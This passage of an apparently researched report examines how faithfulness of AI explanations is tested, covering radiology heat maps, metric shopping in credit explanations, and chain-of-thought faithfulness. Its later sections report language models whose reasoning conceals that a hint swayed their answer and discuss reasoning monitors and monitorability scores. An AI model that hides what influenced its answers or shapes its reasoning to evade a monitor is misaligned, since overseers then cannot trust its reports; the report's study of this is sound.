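The rules on diagnostic performance are far more exact. A US regulation, 21 CFR 892.2090, covers software that helps detect and diagnose disease in radiology images. It requires developers to describe the test protocol and datasets they fixed in advance, and to report the software's standalone accuracy with measures such as sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the software correctly identifies as disease-free.

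The developer must test on representative patients and include enough people from important subgroups to give a confidence interval for each. For example, if software finds 180 of 200 collapsed lungs, its sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 85% to 93%. A developer who tested only 20 patients and found 18 would report the same 90%, but the reader could see from the wider interval that the estimate is less certain. The table compares these requirements with what the FDA asks about explanations in the documents described above.

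| | Diagnosis | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as correct | Agreement with the patient's true condition | Not defined |
| Measure | Sensitivity, specificity or another measure of diagnostic accuracy | None named |
| Test cases | Representative patients, with enough in important subgroups | Not specified |
| Uncertainty | Confidence intervals, including for subgroups | Not specified |
| Study | Test of the software alone, with a side-by-side comparison or a study of readers where applicable | Validation for users in the 2025 draft; usability testing "in some cases" for decision support |

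Developers still have some choice over diagnostic measures. They could lower the score at which the software reports disease, which raises sensitivity and reduces specificity, and emphasise whichever measure looks better. But a biopsy, a later scan or a panel of experts can establish whether the patient had the disease. Explanations have no equivalent reference, so regulators could not just copy the diagnostic rules and replace "sensitivity" with "faithfulness".

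The regulation contains one requirement that could apply to a heat map, a coloured overlay marking the parts of an image that mattered most to the model. If software shows where a finding is, the developer must test how accurately it does so. Passing that test could easily be mistaken for proof of faithfulness.

### A heat map that looks right

Suppose a model gives a chest X-ray a score of 0.90 for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air trapped in the chest. The heat map is brightest at the top of the left lung, where the radiologist can see the trapped air. A chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to let the air out, enters lower down, outside the bright area.

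When an auditor edits the image to remove the visible signs of trapped air, the score falls only to 0.85. When the auditor removes only the tube, the score falls to 0.30. The model has mostly learned to recognise patients whom doctors have already treated. The heat map would pass a localisation test because it marks the disease, even though it does not mark what the model used. A map that faithfully showed what the model used would highlight the tube and fail that test.

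The tube could also run through the bright area. Covering that area would then lower the score sharply, so the map would also do well on a deletion test. The map would be correct about the location, but the radiologist would still draw the wrong conclusion, because a bright patch cannot show which of the things inside it affected the score.

Models do learn to rely on chest drains. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examined a model trained to find pneumothorax on chest X-rays. Given one patient with the condition and one without, the model scored the affected patient higher about 94% of the time when that patient had a drain, but only 77% of the time among affected patients without drains, who most need a diagnosis.

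Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021) tested eight common heat-map methods in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, using two public sets of chest X-rays, one for pneumothorax and one for pneumonia. They measured how well each map matched the abnormality that experts had marked, and whether the maps stayed similar when they retrained the model or used a different type of network. They also replaced the model's learned weights with random numbers, because a map that hardly changes after that cannot be showing what the model learned.

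All eight methods failed at least one test. The scores for matching the marked abnormality, where 1 is perfect, were as follows:

| | Eight heat map methods | Network trained to locate the abnormality |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 0.024 to 0.224 | 0.404 |
| Pneumonia | 0.160 to 0.519 | 0.596 |

These scores are weak evidence about faithfulness, because a low score could mean either that the map misrepresents the model or that it correctly shows the model relying on the wrong part of the image. The test with random weights is more informative. Five of the eight methods failed it on the pneumothorax images, and two failed it on the pneumonia images. At least three methods therefore failed on the pneumothorax images but passed on the pneumonia images, so a developer free to choose the dataset could have reported a pass for them. A pass would also prove little, since a map can respond to the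 model's weights and still misrepresent how the model uses the image.

Radiologists cannot be relied on to notice the problem. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomised study in which 457 US clinicians diagnosed the causes of breathing failure in written cases that included chest X-rays. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. A deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, or by 9.1 points when it came with heat maps. The difference of 2.3 points (after rounding) could be due to chance. Specialist radiologists might do better than these hospital clinicians, but the result counts against assuming that an explanation will alert users to a faulty model.

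### Should regulators ask for explanations at all?

*The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current explainability methods cannot justify trust in a decision about an individual patient. When a heat map highlights part of a lung, the doctor has to guess what the model detected there, and people tend to assume it was what they would have looked for. The paper recommends thorough validation on patients from the developer's own hospitals and elsewhere, and cautions against requiring explainability for clinical use. Doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanisms they do not fully understand, because trials have shown that the drugs work.

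The pneumothorax model supports their argument. Separate results for patients without drains revealed its weakness without a heat map. A developer that makes no claim about how a model reached its output also has no faithfulness score to shop for.

But someone had to think of drains before anyone could test for them. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) made this point in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*. They used explanation methods to examine models that seemed to detect COVID-19 accurately on chest X-rays, and found that the models relied on features unrelated to the disease, such as the markers that label the left and right sides of an image. Testing the models on images from new hospitals revealed many of their errors. Some shortcuts also worked at the new hospitals, though, so good results there did not prove that a model had learned to recognise the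 disease. The paper concluded that developers should have to use explanation methods before clinical deployment.

The two positions are closer than they first appear. Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can help developers find faults in a model, and object mainly to using them to reassure a doctor about one patient. An investigator can treat a heat map as a clue and test it by editing the image. A doctor with a patient waiting will not do that, so the map the doctor sees has to be reliable already.

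Another objection concerns patients' rights and doctors' responsibilities. *Explainability for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, 2020) argues that leaving explanations out of clinical decision support threatens core ethical values in medicine. A patient who knows that the software has a sensitivity of 90% still knows little about why it flagged their scan, and a doctor who cannot see the reason may struggle to justify overruling it. This is a good argument, but it supports only faithful explanations.

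For now, a US developer can largely follow the advice of Ghassemi and colleagues by proving that an X-ray model works and leaving out the heat map. In the EU, the AI Act will require outputs that deployers can interpret, so good clinical results alone will not be enough. A developer there might satisfy a notified body with clear instructions and well-calibrated confidence scores. If the developer uses a heat map instead, the clinical study will not show whether the map accurately reflects how the model works, and the developer will have to choose a separate test.

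## How much could a developer gain by choosing the metric, and does it happen?

A developer that can choose among faithfulness tests can greatly increase the chance that a worthless explanation passes one. If such an explanation has a 5% chance of passing each test and the tests are independent, it has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten tests and a 64% chance of passing at least one of twenty. Experiments on image, text and tabular data show that the choice of test can change which explanation looks best. None of the studies or company documents described below records a firm exploiting this in a real audit.

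### The arithmetic of choice

Suppose a bank approves an explanation method once it passes a faithfulness test, and each test mistakenly passes 5% of worthless explanations. A worthless explanation fails all of n independent tests with probability 0.95ⁿ, so:

chance of at least one pass = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

Real tests overlap because they examine the same explanations of the same model and often remove the same inputs. If two tests always gave the same verdict, the developer would gain nothing by running both. The table shows how the gain shrinks as the scores become more correlated. It assumes that the scores follow a bell curve and that every pair of tests is equally correlated.

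| Tests tried | Independent tests | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 25% | 12% |
| 20 | 64% | 34% | 14% |
| 96 | 99% | 56% | 19% |

A developer could run 96 tests with four metrics by trying each with four baselines, three group sizes and two samples of applicants. Many of the scores would be correlated, but even at a correlation of 0.9, a worthless explanation's chance of passing at least one test is nearly four times the 5% that a reader of the file would assume.

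Some metrics overlap more than others. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) found that metrics which remove pixels step by step, such as deletion and insertion, tend to rank explanation methods much as faithfulness correlation does. A developer who tries only those metrics gains less than their number suggests. The overlap can also mislead an auditor, who may treat matching scores from three similar tests as independent confirmation. The study warns of this selection bias. It also traced much of the disagreement it found to occlusion, which explains an output by removing parts of the image and did unusually well on a metric that also disturbs parts of the image. A developer can therefore look for a metric that resembles its explanation method, without running a long series of tests.

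Choosing the sample works differently, because two random samples of applicants are close to independent. Suppose a method's faithfulness correlation averages 0.70 across samples of 200 applicants, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the pass mark is 0.75. A single sample would reach the pass mark about 16% of the time, and the best of ten samples about 82%. Larger samples would reduce this gain.

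The 5% error rate is an assumption, and some published metrics seem to do much worse. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) introduced a measure called diagnosticity to check the metrics themselves. It takes pairs in which one explanation is more faithful than the other, and asks how often the metric prefers the right one:

diagnosticity = P(metric prefers u to v, given that u is more faithful than v)

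The true order is normally unknown, so the study compared real explanations with random ones. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) then measured the diagnosticity of four text metrics. A version of sufficiency averaged 0.349 and a version of comprehensiveness 0.394, while the paper's revised versions reached 0.462 and 0.529. Choosing at random would score 0.5. Rating the two explanations as equal also lowers a metric's score, so 0.349 does not mean that the metric rated the random explanation higher 65% of the time. Still, a metric that so often fails to rate a real explanation above a random one cannot provide close to 95% protection against worthless explanations.

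High diagnosticity would not show that a metric is the right one to use either. As Shanklin and colleagues point out, a metric can be reliable without measuring the right thing. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness could both score faithful explanations above random ones every time and still lead a lender to put different reasons in an adverse action notice.

### How far the metrics disagree in practice

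The early evidence that metrics disagree came from work on images. According to Sarpong and Commey, Tomsett and colleagues (2020) found that the method one metric ranked highest was often the one another ranked lowest. Some metrics also depended heavily on settings that their inventors had not documented.

Researchers at the US bank Capital One extended the question to tabular data, the kind that lenders use. Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, took three attribution methods and ran each with four reference cases, which gave them twelve sets of explanations. They added a set of random numbers as a control. They then ranked all the sets with three metrics on five datasets, one of which describes 1,000 German credit applicants. The metrics worked as follows:

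- Prediction gap disturbs the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and records how far the output moves.
- Ablation disturbs the inputs in order of rank and tracks how quickly the model's performance falls.
- Bottleneck distance compares the overall shape of each set of explanations with the others, and favours the set that most resembles the rest.

The results of Barr and colleagues are more mixed than their conclusion that the metrics show little consensus about faithfulness. In their list of the top three explanations for each dataset, prediction gap and ablation have the same three in the same order on all five datasets, although their full rankings differ. Only bottleneck distance gives different results. Barr and colleagues acknowledge that this metric has no built-in notion of faithfulness and will probably rank a poor explanation first if most of the candidates are poor. A developer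 would be more likely to cite prediction gap or ablation.

Changing the settings of a single metric had a larger effect. On a dataset of emails with 57 inputs, Barr and colleagues calculated the prediction gap for one attribution method while varying how many top-ranked inputs they disturbed. With 11 or fewer, explanations that used emails of the opposite class as the reference scored best. From 12 to 41, explanations that used a sample of the training data scored best, and above 41, those that used the median of each input did. Barr and colleagues found no theoretical reason to prefer any of these numbers, so a developer who preferred any of the three references could have picked a number that ranked it first. The ranking also depended on the kind of disturbance. With one common kind of random noise, the metric ranked the random numbers above the explanations that used medians.

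Barr and colleagues also ran a test where the correct ranking was known. They took correct explanations of a simple model and shuffled a growing share of them among the cases, so that each version was less faithful than the last. Only ablation ranked the versions correctly. Prediction gap sometimes gave a more heavily shuffled version a better score.

These results are at least three years old, but later work still finds the problem. Picard and colleagues, whose manuscript dates from June 2024 but appeared in December 2025, ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods with over 2,000 photographs and a widely used image model, changing only the baseline. The baselines variously added noise, filled the gap with a single value, shuffled or averaged nearby pixels, or kept only part of the image's fine or coarse pattern. The ranking of the methods changed so much that Picard and colleagues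 warn someone could choose a baseline to favour a particular method.

Picard and colleagues also checked whether a fully "removed" image is neutral. When they gave the model an image made only of baseline filler, it still predicted a class with confidence for most of the baselines they tried. In those cases, the deletion score partly reflects the model's response to the filler. Another group had proposed a combined metric to make the rankings consistent, but it did not fully do so once Picard and colleagues added more methods and baselines.

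*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, April 2025) found a more basic failure when it compared established heat-map methods with maps that marked pixels at random, using four image models. A useful test should rank the random maps clearly last. Deleting pixels often failed to separate the random maps from the real ones on all four models. Replacing pixels with an average colour had the same problem on three models, and blurring had it on one. The likely cause is that the edited images look so strange that the model changes its answer whichever pixels the tester removes. In the paper's examples, the model changed its prediction after random edits that left most of the picture visible.

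Cohen and colleagues propose a replacement test in which an image generator repaints the pixels that a heat map marks as important, so that they show the model's second most likely answer. The tester then checks whether the model switches to that answer. This test separated real maps from random ones more clearly than the older tests did. On three of the models, the older tests put a method called SmoothGrad first, while the new one favoured GradCAM or FullGrad. But the evidence for the new metric is weaker than the evidence against the old ones. Cohen and colleagues support it partly by showing that its rankings match human preferences, which is a test of plausibility. The metric also works only for images whose second most likely answer the generator can draw. It would still give auditors another defensible option, and choosing it could change which method ranks first.

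Disagreement between pass-or-fail tests gives the most direct estimate of what a developer could gain. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two such tests to explanations that four older language models wrote for about 310 commonsense questions. The results imply the following differences in pass rate:

| Model | Tests disagree | Only the first test passes | Only the second test passes | Gain from choosing the first test |
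|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 51% | 95 | 63 | 10 points |
| Llama 70B | 54% | 131 | 37 | 30 points |
| Llama 8B | 52% | 117 | 45 | 23 points |
| Mistral 7B | 36% | 74 | 37 | 12 points |

On average, the tests disagreed on 48% of the explanations, and choosing the first test would have raised the reported pass rate by about 19 percentage points. The gain is smaller than the rate of disagreement because many disagreements cancel out. A developer that could switch tests for each explanation would gain more, but an auditor would notice the switching more easily.

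Developers have many metrics to choose from, and the number is still growing. Earlier reviews listed between 10 and 90 individual metrics, while Dembinsky and colleagues counted more than 360. Not all of these measure faithfulness, but a single metric can also have many settings, and Barr and colleagues got three different winners from one metric by changing its settings.

### Credit tools under common criteria

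A developer cannot choose the test if an outsider sets it. The US non-profit FinRegLab tried this for credit with the Stanford researchers Blattner and Spiess. For *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), they gave identical credit models to seven companies that sell explanation tools, and ran several open-source tools on the same models. The models ranged from a simple logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of inputs, and the data came from a US credit bureau.

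Nobody knew the true explanation for any refusal, so Blattner and Spiess compared the tools with benchmarks. They took the inputs that a tool had named as reasons for a refusal, changed them in the applicant's favour, and measured how far the predicted risk of default fell. They did the same with randomly chosen inputs and with inputs closely correlated with the named ones. They also checked whether other applicants with similar values for the named inputs tended to be refused too.

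Some tools clearly beat the benchmarks, while others did no better than correlated inputs or even inputs picked at random. Tools that did well on simple models tended to do well on complex ones, but the gap between the best and worst tools was wider for complex models. The better tools also agreed with one another much of the time. On complex models they often identified different inputs, such as missed payments over 30 days and missed payments over 90 days, but most of these differences disappeared when Blattner and Spiess grouped related inputs.

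These results limit how much a developer could gain by choosing a metric. Common criteria could not have separated the tools so clearly if every explanation were equally good on some reasonable test. Metric shopping is therefore likely to help most when a company has a weak tool and needs a favourable test, or when good tools perform about equally well. Companies with weak tools may exist, since at least some of the tools that did no better than chance were available to lenders.

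The study could rank tools against one another and against the benchmarks, but it could not show that any tool had found the true reasons. Its models had not gone through the repeated testing and revision that a lender's would. The credit bureau's confidentiality rules also hid the descriptions of some inputs, so nobody could translate those inputs into the reasons that appear on a notice. The benchmark test resembles comprehensiveness more than sufficiency, because it changes the named inputs and leaves the rest alone, and another outsider might have chosen a different test. Even so, FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) fairly concludes from the study that lenders can test explanation tools systematically without knowing the true explanations.

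### Who gains from a flattering score

An engineer looking for faults in a model wants to know if its explanations are wrong, so a generous test is no help. Incentives change when the explanation has to satisfy someone else. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) addresses settings where the party giving the explanation and the party receiving it have opposed interests. For example, a refused loan applicant wants grounds to challenge the decision, while the lender wants it to stand. Shanklin and colleagues cite the paper for the point that ambiguity in post-hoc explanations can let a provider choose ones that are hard to contest.

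The same reasoning applies to the tests, but here the developer wants approval and the opposing party is the auditor, who is supposed to want the truth. A poor faithfulness score could delay a launch, force the developer to replace its explanation method, or lead the bank to choose a simpler and less accurate model. Getting a good score takes only another run of the software. The applicant, who would lose most from a bad explanation, takes no part in the audit. If the developer is a vendor, the bank buying the system may also want it to pass so that the bank can use it.

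Developers can also build models that yield misleading explanations, but choosing a generous metric is cheaper and easier to defend.

Legal penalties for sending applicants inaccurate reasons or misleading a regulator discourage metric shopping. A developer that misleads its auditor may also mislead itself and miss a fault that later causes losses. A vendor could lose customers if an independent comparison exposed a weak tool, although FinRegLab's study posed little such threat because it did not set out to identify the best or worst companies. The balance of incentives will differ between firms, and a plausible motive for metric shopping does not show that any firm has done it.

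### What developers are known to do

Metric shopping is a well-founded concern, but none of the sources here documents it in a real explainability audit. Evidence would have to show that a developer ran several faithfulness tests and left out the unfavourable ones because of their results. It could come from test logs, an enforcement case or an interview with someone who had done it.

The closest interview evidence is about explanation methods rather than metrics. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree, for example about which inputs mattered most.

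Krishna and colleagues then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to another 25 people, about half from universities and half from industry, and asked which one they would rely on. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that one explanation better matched the person's intuition. Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. Participants also favoured popular methods, choosing a version of SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and the least popular method in only 7%.

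Fourteen people in this second group had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules, such as using a favourite method, five had no way of resolving the conflict, and two said they would use something like a faithfulness metric. The paper reports that 86% (12 people) used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do. The sample is small and dated, but it shows professionals choosing explanations with no agreed standard, though not choosing them to get a favourable result. Most of those who preferred a familiar method seem to have done so out of habit.

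Company documents show developers choosing their own tests. Zest AI, which sells credit models to US lenders, took part in the FinRegLab study and later adapted its method. Its *Model Explainability* (2025) describes testing each reason on a notice by replacing the inputs behind it with values from approved borrowers and rerunning the model. The reason counts as valid if the applicant's score improves and the reason drops off the list of principal reasons. In the paper's invented example, an applicant has a 58% predicted risk of default, and "recent delinquencies" is the top reason for her refusal. With no delinquencies, her risk falls to 27% and the reason leaves the top five.

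Zest AI then reports results for a real model. Across eight reasons, scores improved by an average of 15% to 53%, and the reasons fell by an average of 5 to 16 places. The company concludes that its method gives accurate reasons.

The test can catch one serious error, a notice that names an input the model ignores, because replacing that input would leave the score unchanged. But it is easier to pass than FinRegLab's test in at least two ways. The published results include no comparison with randomly chosen reasons, so a reader cannot tell whether a 15% improvement is large. The fall in rank is also weak evidence. Once Marie's delinquencies match those of approved borrowers, any method that compares her with approved borrowers will attribute little to delinquencies, whether or not they were a principal reason for the refusal.

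The test also checks only the reasons named in the notice. Regulation B forbids leaving out a principal reason, but every named reason could pass the test even if the notice omitted a more important one. Zest AI rejects "drop one", a method that explains a model by removing one input at a time, because it cannot account for interactions between inputs. The company's own validation has a similar weakness because it replaces the inputs behind one reason at a time.

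None of this amounts to metric shopping. Zest AI describes its test openly and gives a sensible reason for changing FinRegLab's version, which did not group inputs into the broader reasons that lenders put on notices. Nothing in the paper suggests the company tried other tests and hid the results. The example does show how a vendor's chosen test can reach a bank's files. Zest AI says it includes a demonstration that the reasons are accurate in each client's model risk documents. A bank's validator who read only that demonstration would see a pass and would have to know about other tests to ask for them.

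Researchers have warned about metric shopping without naming cases. Seth and Sankarapu list ways to manipulate explanation metrics, such as adjusting settings to get a desired outcome or tuning explanations to score well on one metric. They cite experiments showing that this can work, but no audit in which it happened. *What faithfulness metrics should general claims about CoT*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a similar concern about system cards, the documents in which AI developers describe a new model's abilities and risks. In a system card, a developer might use one metric to draw a general conclusion about a model's written reasoning when an equally valid metric would support the opposite conclusion. The post presents this as something to avoid in future and does not accuse any developer of it.

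The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that metric shopping is rare. Technical files and validation reports are mostly private, and developers would have most reason to leave out the results they discarded. The AI Act's duty to keep such files is not yet in force, and US guidance requires no faithfulness score. A developer that doesn't have to report a score has little need to shop for a good one. Of the 14 practitioners who told Krishna and colleagues how they handled disagreements, only two mentioned using a metric, so in 2022 it may have been more common not to measure faithfulness at all.

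## Does the problem change when a language model explains itself?

A developer has at least as much room to shop for a metric when a language model explains itself. Two methods of judging the same written reasoning rated one model 99% and 68% faithful. Most of the legal duties to explain would cover a language model's explanation, but none specifies a test. The main US guidance on bank models excludes generative AI.

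Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model can also give reasons afterwards if asked. Suppose a bank gives a language model the refused applicant's whole file and asks for a recommendation. The model writes that the credit history is too short and recommends refusal. This explanation doesn't assign a number to each input, so a tester cannot calculate its infidelity or faithfulness correlation. It is likely to be plausible, because developers train these models to write fluent, sensible text, but it may not describe what produced the recommendation.

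### Three ways to score written reasons

The most common test uses a hint. The tester asks a multiple-choice question and records the model's answer, then asks it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favours B. The tester keeps only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, because there the hint seems to have made the difference. A judge, often another language model, then checks whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint:

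faithfulness rate = cases where the reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ cases where the hint changed the answer

At the bank, the hint could be a note in the file from a colleague who favours refusal.

Another approach is to interfere with the reasoning itself. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) uses two such tests. The first replaces the written reasoning with three dots and has the model answer again. If the answer changes, the test counts the reasoning as faithful, because the answer depended on it. The second alters the model so that it "unlearns" one reasoning step at a time, and counts the reasoning as faithful if unlearning at least one step changes the answer.

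The third approach tests whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's behaviour. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, show a second model a case and the first model's answer, then ask it to predict the first model's answer to a slightly different case. It predicts once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

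gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes this test from an easier version, in which the predictor infers the original case's answer from the explanation. An explanation can pass the easier version just by giving the answer away.

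These tests can contradict each other because, like sufficiency and comprehensiveness, they check different claims. Suppose the bank's model decides to refuse as soon as it reads the file, then accurately writes that the credit history is too short. Replacing that explanation with dots would not change the recommendation, so the explanation would fail that test. It would still help a reader predict that the model would approve a similar applicant with a longer history. Now suppose the colleague's note leads the model to write an argument against the applicant that doesn't mention the note, and the recommendation depends on that argument. The reasoning would pass the test with dots but fail the hint test.

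### How far the scores move

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran the hint test on two reasoning models, the company's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, using six kinds of hint. Claude acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time (Young, 2026, *Lie to Me*). Many people took these low rates as a warning against relying on written reasoning. But a few months earlier, Chua and Evans (2025) had found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a similar cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model not trained to reason, an increase they called promising.

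Those two studies used different prompts and cues, so the gap between 39% and 59% cannot be attributed to the metric alone. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, avoided this problem by applying three judges to the same 10,276 pieces of reasoning, all from cases where a hint had changed the answer. The first judge searched for set phrases, such as "the professor suggested". The second did the same but sent any case without a match to a panel of three language models. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer. The table shows the share of reasoning that each judge called faithful.

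| Model | Phrase search | Phrase search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the twelve models when the panel judged and seventh when Claude Sonnet 4 did, while OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third. Either developer could therefore cite a respectable judge that ranked its model above the other.

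The judges disagreed most about hints that appealed to the model's tendency to please, such as the professor's opinion. The panel version rated 97.3% of that reasoning faithful, while Claude Sonnet 4 rated only 53.9% faithful. In a typical case, the model wrote that the professor had suggested B and that its own careful analysis also led to B. The phrase search counted that mention as enough to make the reasoning faithful, but Claude Sonnet 4 did not, because the text presented the hint as incidental.

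Young considers both readings defensible, but the stricter one suits an audit better. The model had given a different answer before it saw the hint, so its claim to have reached B independently is probably false. A lender that mentioned a factor only to deny that it mattered would mislead an applicant in the same way. Claude Sonnet 4 is still not a reliable standard. The study had no human judgements to compare with Claude's, and Claude accepted a vague phrase about the "expected format" as a reference to a hint hidden in the question's metadata.

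A developer could also choose which type of hint to test. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the overall rate was 35.5% for hints about the model's own earlier answer and 79.4% for hints involving unethical information. The choice of text the judge reads matters just as much. A keyword search in *Lie to Me* found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning that came before the answers, but in only about 28.6% of the answers. A loan applicant would normally see only the answer, so a developer could report the higher figure even though users see the text that acknowledges hints less often.

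Switching to a different kind of test can change the verdict. Zaman and Srivastava ran the hint test on three small models and found at least 80% of the reasoning unfaithful in every setting. They then applied their other tests to the reasoning that had failed. Replacing it with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% of cases in one setting. For one model, the unlearning test detected a faithful step in at least half of the cases it could assess.

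They argue that the hint test often mistakes an incomplete explanation for an unfaithful one. As evidence, they had the models write many versions of their reasoning and estimated the chance that at least one version in a batch would mention the hint. With the professor's hint and batches of 16, the chance was nearly 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. Larger batches made little difference with the other kinds of hint.

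This evidence is weaker than it looks, because reporting the best of several attempts inflates the score. If a model mentioned the hint at random in 13% of its attempts, it would have an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. An applicant receives only one explanation. A lender also could not defend that explanation as merely incomplete, because Regulation B forbids leaving out a principal reason.

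Explanations do better on the prediction test. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, drawn from data on heart disease, income, bank marketing and other subjects. Every model's explanations improved prediction, with gains of 11% to 37%. But between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the altered case wrong after reading them. A vendor could therefore truthfully report that its model's explanations improve prediction even if some applicants received highly misleading ones.

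The prediction test also has settings to choose. Mayne and colleagues used altered cases from real records that differed from the original in at most two features, and they acknowledge that the result's validity depends on this choice. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, edited prompts from real conversations. In one experiment, a model misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in 1 of 30 after they renamed two misleadingly named parameters. They count a claimed cause as true if the edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change is 15 points or less. They exclude claims that fall in between, so an auditor would need to know these cut-offs as well as the score.

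Karvonen and colleagues also cite a training method that gained 35 points in a hint setting but only 2 on more general questions. A developer that reported only the hint result would greatly overstate the improvement. Examining the model's internal activity may not solve the problem either. When Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI predictor three tools for reading that activity, none improved its predictions beyond what it could infer from the conversation alone.

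### What developers publish

As Mayne and colleagues note, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Recent system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI focus on the related question of whether someone watching the model could detect misbehaviour.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls this monitorability. A second model, the monitor, reads the first model's reasoning and answers a question about what it did. In one group of tests, which resembles the hint test, the tester changes something in the task and the monitor has to say whether the change influenced the answer. OpenAI's score, g-mean², multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. The ordinary hint test does not penalise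 false alarms, so the two scores are on different scales.

OpenAI's results depend on what the monitor can see. On average, Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, when the monitor saw only the reasoning, but higher when it saw only actions and final answers. The same reversal occurred in a health test called "Patient Opinion". In its reasoning, Astra justified its answers on grounds that looked independent of the tester's change, even though that change had influenced them. Yet its final answers cited the change more often than its predecessor's did. OpenAI reported both results, but a developer could have claimed either progress or decline by publishing only one.

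Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, has a section on how well the model can control what its reasoning contains, but none on the faithfulness of reasoning. It treats strong control as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Measurements of this control cannot be compared with OpenAI's g-mean², which measures how well a monitor detects what a model did. Even two g-mean² scores are comparable only if both developers used the same tasks and monitor and the models' reasoning was similar in length, because longer reasoning generally scores better.

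Neither kind of figure measures whether the stated reasons are true. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) separates the link between a model's computation and its written reasoning from the link between that reasoning and a monitor, and treats each as having its own limits. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) likewise distinguishes its measure of whether people can follow the reasoning from faithfulness.

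General claims about faithfulness are especially sensitive to the metric. In Anthropic's 2025 study, unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a system card that relied on the hint test could report that shorter reasoning tends to be more faithful. Another reasonable metric could measure how much hidden meaning a model can pack into a text of a given length. Models trained to be brief might pack more into each word and so do worse on this metric, which would support the opposite conclusion. No evidence shows that current models behave this way, but the example shows why a general claim should rest on more than one test.

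### Which rules would apply

The rules that govern a decision mostly apply however the explanation was produced, while the US guidance on testing models depends on the technology.

| Rule | Would it cover an explanation written by a language model? |
|---|---|
| Regulation B (US credit) | Yes. The reasons must be accurate however the lender produces them. |
| SR 26-2 (US bank models) | No. It excludes generative AI. |
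| OCC framework of November 2026 | Yes, but it creates no enforceable standard. |
| Guideline E-23 (Canada) | Probably, from May 2027, because its definition of a model includes AI. |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Yes, for certain fully automated decisions. |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Yes, if the language model is part of a high-risk system, once those duties apply. |
| FDA criteria for decision-support software | Yes. They concern what the software does and whether a professional can review the basis for its advice. |

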